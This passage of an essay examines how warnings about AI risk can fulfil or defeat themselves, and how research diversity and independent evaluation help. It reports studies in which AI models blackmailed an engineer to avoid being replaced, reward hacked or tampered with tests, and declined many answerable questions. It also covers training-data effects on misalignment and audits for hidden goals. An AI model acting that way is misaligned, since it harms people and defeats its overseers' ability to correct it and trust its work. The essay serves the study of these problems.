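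The Imperial report seems to have changed the advice scientists gave. In early March, the government's scientific advisory group was still offering ministers a choice of measures. The group discussed the report on 16 March, and two days later it recommended only one measure, closing schools immediately. A graph in the report showed demand for intensive care rising far above the number of beds, and some advisers may not have grasped the size of the gap before. The report also affected policy. The government changed its strategy on the day the report was published and adopted almost all of the recommended measures within days. The projections may also have influenced people directly. In many places people reduced social contact before any rule required it, but van Basshuysen and colleagues call this part of their argument more speculative, since people were also reacting to other news.

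Far fewer people then died than the report had projected for a Britain without strict measures, and critics called the model too pessimistic. Van Basshuysen and colleagues reply that these critics mistook a projection for a prediction. A projection describes what would happen under stated conditions, and the government had changed the conditions, as the modelers had hoped. Van Basshuysen and colleagues compare the modelers to a doctor who tells a patient that he will probably have a heart attack within ten years unless he changes his habits. If the patient changes them and stays well, nobody thinks the doctor incompetent.

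The criticism may still have done harm. In autumn 2020, as infections rose again, the advisory group called with growing urgency for a short lockdown, but the government refused. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think doubts about the spring projections may have been one reason. If so, one successful warning made the next less persuasive, much as in the example where belief falls from 40% to 20%.

Conditional forecasts were only a partial solution. The Imperial model's results depended heavily on how well social distancing would work. That depended on how frightened people were, which in turn depended partly on the model. Even a pathogen's fatality rate depends partly on the population it infects, according to Nautilus' *What's Missing in Pandemic Models*.

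Van Basshuysen and colleagues think modelers should never build a model to produce a particular reaction, even though an inflated forecast might save more lives, because this would be deceitful and would destroy trust in models. They think people may still judge a model afterwards partly by the good it did. They prefer models that include people's likely response to the forecast.

Epidemiologists had large advantages over people who forecast AI risk. They could count deaths every day, compare countries with different policies, and draw on earlier epidemics. If even they found it hard to tell an exaggerated warning from one that helped prevent the harm it predicted, it will be much harder to do so for an AI catastrophe, which has never happened. People already disagree about what AI releases that cause no visible harm show about the risk.

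### Warnings that bring precautions

Warnings about AI have brought money and attention to safety. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites the grants that OpenAI has offered since 2023 for research on controlling superhuman AI, and $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to safety research. This spending shows that people responded to the warnings, but not that their response reduced the danger.

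A better-documented case began with a test that Anthropic reported in 2025. The test placed AI models from many developers in a fictional company that planned to replace them, and they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent it. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team, who said that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". The company also changed how it trained its models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, so someone who tested only those models might think the original concern was unfounded.

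Part of the improvement may be narrower than it looks. Anthropic trained two of the newer models on scenarios much like the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a more technical account of the same work, reports that such training lowered the blackmail score without improving behavior on a broader set of tests. Training a model to give thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas improved its behavior on both the blackmail test and the broader set. The warning led to precautions, but a perfect score doesn't show how much of the danger they removed.

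### Warnings that attract builders

Evidence that warnings speed up AI development is mostly anecdotal. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, a LessWrong post, collects possible cases. One is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay which argued that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that the United States had to get there before China. The post suggests that the essay helped bring about Stargate, a huge data-center project that its backers announced at the White House in January 2025. The post also includes a suggestion by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who says that the blogger Scott Alexander strongly influenced several leading AI companies. Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" describes how competition traps people in races that nobody wants, and Ngo wonders whether Alexander helped bring about what he described.

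These stories are plausible, and some people did found AI companies because they feared what others would build. But the post gives no way to tell what would have happened without the essays. Companies expected to earn a lot of money from data centers, and might have built them just as fast if nobody had written about superintelligence.

Other beliefs might slow a race. The same post quotes *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on how states could deter each other from racing to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that deterrence would work without long treaty negotiations, provided that states recognize the situation they are in. If so, this claim becomes more accurate as more governments believe it.

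### Stories that enter the training data

Unlike the bank in Merton's example or an epidemic, an AI model can learn from what people write about AI. Models are trained on enormous amounts of text, including science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about AI systems that deceive their makers. A model trained on such text might learn that AIs behave this way, and then behave this way itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, and they can test for it because they control the training data.

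In an early experiment reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues gave Anthropic models extra training on invented documents about Claude. Some documents described a Claude that often reward hacks, which means getting a high score in ways that violate the intent of the task, and others described a Claude that never does. None contained worked examples of reward hacking. In one of the most capable models, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first kind of document and fell to 3.5% after the second. Realistic post-training, which teaches a model how to behave as an assistant, then removed almost all of the increase in the worst behavior, such as tampering with the tests that graded the model's code, though smaller effects sometimes remained.

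Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test that trained models from scratch. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. Only the text about AI differed between the models' training data. They then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The scenarios came in two sets, and the invented documents about AI used in training covered the situations in only one of them.

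| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text plus about 1% documents on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text plus about 1% documents on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

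The second row suggests that what people write about AI makes models worse. It can't show how much of this comes from warnings, because the filter removed about 9% of all the text, including neutral discussion of AI as well as science fiction. The third row tests gloomy writing more directly. The effect is small and didn't last. After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about bad behavior made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained only on ordinary text. The benefit of good examples lasted better through post-training. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the post-trained model from the bottom row chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one from the top row.

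Tice and colleagues' models were too weak to be tested on anything harder than choosing between two written options, which is far from real work. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good behavior, another on the same number about bad behavior, and a third on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. On questions like Tice and colleagues', the copies still ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps between them. In realistic conversations, the two copies trained on the documents behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. On tasks where the model acted by itself, the three did not differ significantly. The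 researchers suggest that training on either kind of document may make it easier for a model to learn what misbehavior to avoid.

Anthropic's results are more favorable to the hypothesis. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs that behave admirably, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such training survived later reinforcement learning. The researchers believe that the blackmail came from what models learn in pretraining, probably from science fiction, and that models fall back on this when post-training has not covered a situation. In support, they found that a model misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it had stopped playing the character it had been taught. This evidence is suggestive, but the success of good stories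 doesn't prove that bad ones caused the problem.

The reason the two companies got different results is unclear. Anthropic's documents explained principles and character, while OpenAI's described an AI choosing one action over another. Anthropic's reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behavior, while OpenAI's trained only abilities.

The documents a model reads seem to matter most when its later training leaves a question open. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that two models given the same fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had read beforehand. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) found that a few contrary training examples can largely override this influence on a model's choices. In one experiment, a model with more than 100 billion parameters had to choose a ship for a trading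 run. It first read 190 million tokens of text about a charter of rules that dispatchers should follow, even when a cheaper ship was available. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest ship was always the one the charter required. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favor profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the second model still endorsed the charter about as much as the first.

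Researchers also disagree about whether training models on certain documents can stop reward hacking from leading to wider misalignment. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes Anthropic research from 2025 in which models that learned reward hacking became misaligned in other ways. The wider misalignment disappeared when the models had been trained on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and being bad. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that such documents gave no protection, and a similar attempt by Tice and colleagues also failed.

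The experiments give pessimists little reason to stop publishing. Gloomy text does little or no harm to models that have had extensive post-training, and helpful text seems to do more good than gloomy text does harm. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* adds that one more scenario is "a drop in the ocean" of everything a model reads. If the problem were serious, companies could filter their training data, which would be far easier than persuading everyone to stop discussing AI risk.

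Its argument that post-training matters more than pretraining is weaker for the situations that worry pessimists most. No developer can train a model on a real opportunity to seize power, so if models fall back on what they have read when they face something unfamiliar, they would do so then. The evidence that they do this is still thin. Alexander Turner, who did most to popularize the hypothesis, called it still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

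### How much of the danger depends on opinion

A skeptic could accept all of this and still think that beliefs matter little. Whether a training method produces a controllable system may be more like a comet's orbit than a bank's solvency, because any flaw in the method will be there however confident its designers are. In the first example's terms, the risk might be 0.4 − 0.02b, so acting on a belief of 10% would leave a risk of 39.8%, and acting on a belief of 40% would leave 39.2%. Some optimists would put the constant near zero and some pessimists would put it near one, but both could agree that the coefficient of b is small. The bandit model's fixed success rate would then be a good approximation.

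Beliefs about AI risk probably don't change the risk from a system that somebody has already designed and is about to switch on, but they do affect whether anyone builds such a system and how much they test it first. Suppose a certain design would cause a catastrophe half the time, whatever people think of it. If there is an 80% chance that somebody builds it, the overall risk is 40%. If a warning reduces that chance to 20%, the overall risk falls to 10%, even though the technology is the same.

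It therefore helps to separate two questions: how dangerous a given system would be with given safeguards, and what people will do about that danger. The answer to the first doesn't change while researchers look for it, so the models' case for letting groups work on it separately still holds. Estimating the overall risk also requires answering the second, and there separation does harm, because a group can't interpret its own results without knowing what precautions the others have taken. Suppose a company adopts a safeguard that a pessimistic institute invented, and its next release goes smoothly. The company may conclude that the danger was never great, and the institute may conclude that its safeguard worked. To find out which is right, they would have to share what they know and then test a similar system without the safeguard, in a setting where its failure could do no harm.

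## Which kinds of diversity still help?

In the basic bandit model, an agent tests only the arm she believes is better, and each test is also a decision whose consequences she bears. Someone will keep testing arm B only if she still believes it is better, which is why so much of the advice drawn from these models is about prolonging disagreement.

A field would keep much of the benefit of diversity and avoid much of the danger if it could vary its research without varying its decisions. Most of the benefit in the models came from varied research. When organizations act differently, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, as in the five-organization example. People can separate belief, research and action. A company can pay an engineer who expects no trouble to spend a year trying to make its system misbehave, and a pessimist can work on safeguards for a system she hopes nobody will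 build. A government can forbid a release and still fund several groups that disagree about how dangerous it would have been.

### Dividing the work by agreement

Wu and O'Connor point out that scientists could agree to divide the work even if they all held the same beliefs. Every scientist could spend a little time on the less promising theory, or a few labs could work on it permanently and tell everyone else what they find.

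Permanent assignments are more dependable in a small field. If each of ten labs chose the less promising theory 10% of the time, nobody would be working on it 35% of the time. Permanently assigning one lab to that theory would prevent these gaps, and the other nine would not have to keep changing equipment and retraining staff. Like the agents who explore on their own, the assigned lab keeps going after discouraging results, so nobody needs to hide other labs' failures from it.

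Wu and O'Connor think that limiting communication would usually do more harm than good. Professional societies could hold fewer conferences and journals could publish more slowly, but scientists want to share their work and have many ways to do it. If the problem turned out to be easy, the field would have slowed itself down for very little. They would rather have funders encourage exploration, and they suggest that funders

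- give most of their money to the most promising approaches but set some aside for the others, and more of it when being right matters more than being quick;
- protect labs that work on unpopular approaches with long-term grants;
- compensate the people who do this work, since they are less likely to get credit for a discovery;
- use lotteries when experts disagree, rejecting clearly weak proposals and drawing among the rest, perhaps with better odds for the approaches most reviewers prefer.

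They also describe several obstacles. Scientists mostly choose their own topics, and nobody can order them to change. Many fields have numerous funders who don't coordinate. In the United States, businesses pay for 72% of research and development, and their aims may differ from those of public funders. Labs can't easily switch to a new subject when their equipment and skills suit the old one. The most serious obstacle is that a funder has to know which approaches are promising, even though scientists often disagree about what their results mean. Lotteries help because nobody has to settle the disagreement first.

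AI safety research may need more than a grant, because only the companies can give a researcher full access to their most capable models. A researcher assigned to investigate an idea may also try less hard than one who believes it. Suppose a committed pessimist has a 50% chance of finding a certain hidden flaw within a year, while someone who doubts the flaw exists has a 30% chance. Two doubters working independently would have a 51% chance of finding it. So a funder can make up for a lack of conviction by paying more people, as long as somebody has already thought of the flaw.

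### Questions that nobody has asked

Funders can only assign researchers to approaches that somebody has already proposed. The bandit model begins with a fixed list of arms, and Wu and O'Connor note that it leaves out how scientists come up with new theories. They think people with different backgrounds and assumptions may arrive at different ones. This makes diversity of belief harder to replace when a field needs new approaches than when it is dividing researchers among existing ones.

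Currie argues more fully for wide search in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2019). He calls a search "cold" if researchers explore possibilities close to what they already believe, and "hot" if they jump to distant ones. For more than a century, paleontologists divided dinosaurs into two main groups by the shape of their hips. In 2017 a new analysis drew the family tree differently, and its critics could not restore the old tree with any confidence. Researchers could then consider explanations of early dinosaur evolution that the old division had ruled out.

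Currie adds that a community whose members each search narrowly can still search widely if they start from very different beliefs. Optimists and pessimists about AI could help each other this way without any of them being especially adventurous.

Currie doesn't think hot searches are always better. He calls a scientific community "well adapted" if its incentives encourage the kind of research its problem needs. Much of the modeling work is about how scientists respond to given incentives, whereas Currie asks whether those incentives are right for the problem.

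He argues that existential risk needs hot searches. New technologies create dangers with no earlier cases to learn from. A catastrophe would probably involve several complicated systems, such as trade, politics and the climate, that affect one another and that nobody can study separately. Researchers also don't know which dangers to consider or which disciplines will matter.

Scientific careers discourage work on unusual ideas. Reviewers prefer projects with definite goals and likely results. The head of a large lab who pursues a strange idea puts junior colleagues' jobs at risk, and a scientist can lose a good reputation just by taking such an idea seriously. Currie cites an estimate that only 3 or 4% of British PhD students will get a permanent university post, so pursuing an unlikely idea is risky for a young researcher.

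AI safety is a partial test of this explanation, because many of its researchers work outside the institutions that Currie blames. They publish on preprint sites and forums without waiting for peer review, and much of their money comes from donors who worry about catastrophe. Yet Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that their research is still concentrated in a few clusters. A small circle of funders and friends may make a field as cautious as a review committee would. Currie calls his list of causes speculative and leaves open which changes would help.

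### Calls for a more varied field

In 2023, after a workshop on the subject, Futerman and 17 other researchers signed a *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*. They cite Currie and argue that because evidence is so sparse, researchers can reasonably start from several sets of assumptions, and the field should spread its work across them. They also want control of research funding to be spread across the community instead of held by a few donors. They accept that a more varied field would have more conflict and take longer to agree.

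The signatories want more contact between people who disagree. They want to do more than "merely respect each other at a distance", and they hope that arguing will produce ideas that none of them would have had alone. The simplest bandit model can't represent this benefit, because contact in that model can only spread results and make beliefs more alike.

One critic, commenting on a copy of the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked which neglected views deserved another look and which should stay neglected. The statement calls for more of some disciplines, such as anthropology and political science, but doesn't explain how to choose among views when money is short. Another commenter warned that the minority groups best at asserting themselves can crowd out quieter ones. A funder who wanted variety would have to look for the quieter groups.

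Two years earlier, Cremer and Kemp (2021) had made a sharper criticism in *Democratising Risk*, arguing that one set of values, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", dominated the study of existential risk. This approach gives enormous weight to the number and happiness of future beings, and it treats advanced technology as necessary for a good future. By its best-known definition of existential catastrophe, a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology would have suffered one. Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people would agree.

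"Democratising Risk," by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, proposes separating research on what could cause extinction from the ethics of how bad it would be, bringing in people with other values and training, and having assemblies of ordinary citizens judge the policy recommendations of existential risk researchers. In support, it cites work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which diverse groups of problem solvers did better than groups whose members were individually more able. Hong and Page's simulated agents all agree on how good a solution is once one of them finds it, as agents do in epistemic landscape models. Their result therefore supports varied methods better than it supports varied values.

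Cremer and Kemp's stronger argument for the assemblies is that citizens will bear the risk. When the loss falls on everyone, people outside the field have a claim to be heard even if they know less about AI.

### Working apart and then comparing

Wu and O'Connor argue against limiting communication, with one exception. They think researchers who study the same question can benefit from a short period of isolation, because it stops one group's mistakes from spreading to the others.

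The benefit of diversity depends on when people share their conclusions. Suppose 15 evaluators each run an independent test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. If they write down their verdicts before hearing anyone else's, the majority will be right 95% of the time. If they announce their verdicts one after another and each takes the earlier ones into account, the first answer to get two votes ahead will persuade everyone who follows, whatever their own tests show. The group will then be right only 84% of the time, because it never uses most of its evidence. The evaluators could avoid this by publishing their test results as well as their verdicts, but when results are open to interpretation, earlier verdicts can also influence how people interpret them.

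Three real arrangements have kept groups apart and then brought their findings together.

| Arrangement | Kept apart | Shared from the start | Shared later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First black hole images, 2018 | Four teams' images, and their opinions of the data | The telescope data | All the images, after seven weeks |
| Many-labs replications | Each lab's test and results | The hypothesis, and usually the procedure | The results, at the end of the project |
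| OpenAI and Anthropic evaluations, 2025 | Each company's tests and unreleased models | Access to each other's public models | Both companies' findings, published together |

### The black hole teams

The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world to make images of black holes. The dishes leave gaps in the data, so an image depends partly on the choices of the people who make it. Nobody had seen a black hole at this scale before, and the researchers worried that they would influence each other toward the same picture. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019), their account of making the first image, explains that they split into four teams, which could not discuss their results or even which parts of the data might be poor. Two teams used CLEAN, an older method that builds an image from points of light. The other two used newer methods that look for an image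 that fits the data and also meets conditions such as smoothness. According to *Why Do You Think It is a Black Hole?* (2021), the teams separated in June 2018 and showed each other their images in July.

All four images showed a ring of about the same size, brighter in the south, but the ring's thickness and brightness varied considerably. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024) notes that the researchers trusted only the features the images shared.

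The researchers then stopped working in isolation. In this second stage, they ran three software programs with thousands of settings on artificial data for which they knew the correct image. Some of the artificial objects were rings, but one was a solid disk and another was a pair of blobs, so settings that turned everything into a ring would have done badly. They used the settings that did best on the artificial data to make new images of the real black hole. *Coloring Black Holes* (2026) describes how they averaged the three resulting images into the final one.

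The more independent the teams' errors were, the stronger the evidence their agreement provided. Suppose that each team had a 20% chance of producing a false ring. If their errors were independent, all four teams would produce one only 0.16% of the time. If teams that used the same method always made the same mistake, the figure would be 4%. If the error came from the data that all four shared, it would be 20%, and their agreement would be no stronger evidence than one team's result. AI organizations that rely on the same misleading test are in this last position, however little they communicate with each other.

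Independence was also harder to achieve the second time. Five teams worked separately on images of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the center of our galaxy. *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results. III* (2023) reports that the participants already knew from earlier work about problems in the data. The teams were also uncomfortable submitting only one image each, so the organizers let them submit three. People who study AI risk have likewise already seen much of the same evidence and read each other's arguments.

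These teams needed very little of what supporters of separation recommend. Nobody chose them for holding opposing beliefs about rings. They worked apart for seven weeks, knew when they would compare results, and had artificial cases on which anyone could check a method. Organizations founded on opposing views of AI risk may stay apart for years without setting a date to compare results or agreeing on how to compare them.

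### Many labs, and two AI companies

In many-labs projects, which began in psychology, separate groups test the same hypothesis and compare results only at the end. This protects a field from one group's bad luck or wishful thinking. It protects less against a bad procedure, such as the stain in Palmer's ulcer study, because the groups usually all follow the same procedure. The black hole teams had some protection against this because they chose their own methods.

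OpenAI and Anthropic's evaluations of each other's models in the summer of 2025 are closer to the subject. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that they published their findings at the same time. OpenAI (2025) says that each company relaxed some external safeguards on its models that would have interfered with the tests.

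OpenAI and Anthropic each found faults in the other's models. OpenAI found that some attempts to talk models out of their safeguards worked better on Anthropic's Claude models than on its own o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models also declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions designed to be difficult, which avoided errors but made them less useful. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with misuse, but judged o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models.

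OpenAI's own tests had led it to similar conclusions about the strengths of models such as o3. A conclusion that two companies reach despite different tests and competing interests deserves more trust than either company's report alone, just as the ring was more credible because it appeared in all four images. OpenAI also learned from tests it had not thought to run, including some on whether a model would report wrongdoing.

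OpenAI itself described most of the comparison's limits. Each company knew its own models much better than the other's. Some of OpenAI's test conversations came from people who had looked for weak points in OpenAI's models, so those tests could have missed weak points that only Claude had. The exercise covered public models, but by late 2026 many of the companies' employees were most worried about unreleased ones. OpenAI did not try to estimate how likely harm was in the real world, so the exercise combined test results but not judgments of risk. Both companies also build frontier systems, so their agreement can't show whether someone who opposes building them would read the results the same way.

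AI researchers can also create cases with known answers, as the black hole researchers did with artificial data. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked other teams who did not know the goal to investigate. Optimists and pessimists could compare their methods on models like this without first agreeing about how dangerous AI is. Success would be encouraging, but a planted goal may be easier to find than one that developed by accident.

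### How divided the field already is

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They define safety researchers as those who study loss of control and catastrophic risk, and ethics researchers as those who study present harms such as biased decisions. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same group. A chain of five or fewer collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the group labels were shuffled at random.

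Other figures in the study suggest a less extreme division. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two sides, which makes the links look fragile. But the figure was still 53% when the labels were shuffled, so most of this dependence on a few people has nothing to do with the split between safety and ethics. About half of the 4,564 authors had used terms from both fields. People who never write a paper together may also read each other's work.

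This division also differs from the one between optimists and pessimists about catastrophe. Some ethics researchers think talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, but they are not optimists about AI. The study is still useful as an example of two groups that have worked mostly apart for years. Roytburg and Miller think that each has given governments an incomplete account of the danger, and that methods for examining a model's internal workings could help ethics researchers look for bias. They did not measure whether either side learned more from working separately. They want shared tests and conference sessions that bring the two together.

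Transformer describes formally separate AI safety organizations as not very independent. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier AI companies. In the San Francisco Bay Area, researchers, funders and company employees are often friends, housemates or partners.

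One group of critics compares research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers to work on ape language fifty years ago, when enthusiastic researchers saw more in their subjects' behavior than was there. They worry about groupthink because a small set of overlapping authors writes most of the papers on scheming. But close ties also help researchers share findings, since calling a friend is much quicker than publishing a paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere.

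### The case for separate organizations

Separate organizations still offer some protection that varied research inside one organization does not, most clearly against commercial pressure. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched research papers for unflattering implications. Most of their comments were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right, and researchers avoided projects they expected to have trouble publishing. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

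These are anonymous accounts of one company, but any business has the incentive they describe. A company with that incentive could employ hundreds of pessimists and still publish mostly the optimists' findings. An outside institute can publish what its researchers find, and its staff don't lose their jobs if the company dislikes the result.

This is a good reason for an institute to have its own money, managers and right to publish, but not for it to avoid contact with the company. The institute can test the company's models, read its reports and exchange risk estimates with its staff without losing that protection. Outside researchers also face pressures. They may need a company's permission to study its best models, and a donor who is convinced that AI is dangerous may dislike a reassuring result as much as a company dislikes an alarming one.

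Another argument is that a merged field would have one set of blind spots. Suppose that a funder has a 30% chance of overlooking a promising approach to safety. If there is only one funder, the approach has a 30% chance of getting no money. With four funders who judge independently, that chance falls below 1%. Letting any organization act on its own judgment is dangerous for frontier releases, but it is an advantage for most research, because one enthusiastic funder is enough to keep an unpopular approach alive. (Research that would itself create a dangerous system is an exception.)

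But the funders must judge independently. If all four rely on the same advisers, the chance that none of them supports the approach will be close to 30% again. Given the ties Transformer describes, a new organization with the same donors and staff from the same circle would add less variety than it appears to. One donor who knows little about the field's favorite ideas might add more.

Companies can also take advantage of separate camps. Wu and O'Connor describe how tobacco interests paid for research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. The research did not have to be false to help them. An AI company that wanted to delay regulation could support an organization of sincere optimists and cite its work as proof that experts disagree. A government would find this harder to see through if the optimists and pessimists had never examined each other's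 evidence.

Finally, some people fear that a field that pools its judgments will end up with one central decision-maker. Cremer and Kemp warn that governments often use emergencies to take powers they later keep, and that human extinction would be the most persuasive emergency. They point out that fear of a sudden nuclear attack led the United States to let the president alone order a launch. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency powers had more deaths, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster.

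This is a serious objection to giving one body control over what people may study and say about AI, but a weaker objection to making a joint decision on whether to release a particular system. A regulator could hear from several research groups that it neither funds nor controls before making that decision, and would probably make a better one as a result. Cremer and Kemp would add that the public should be able to overrule the regulator, since experts who all trained in the same field can make the same mistake.
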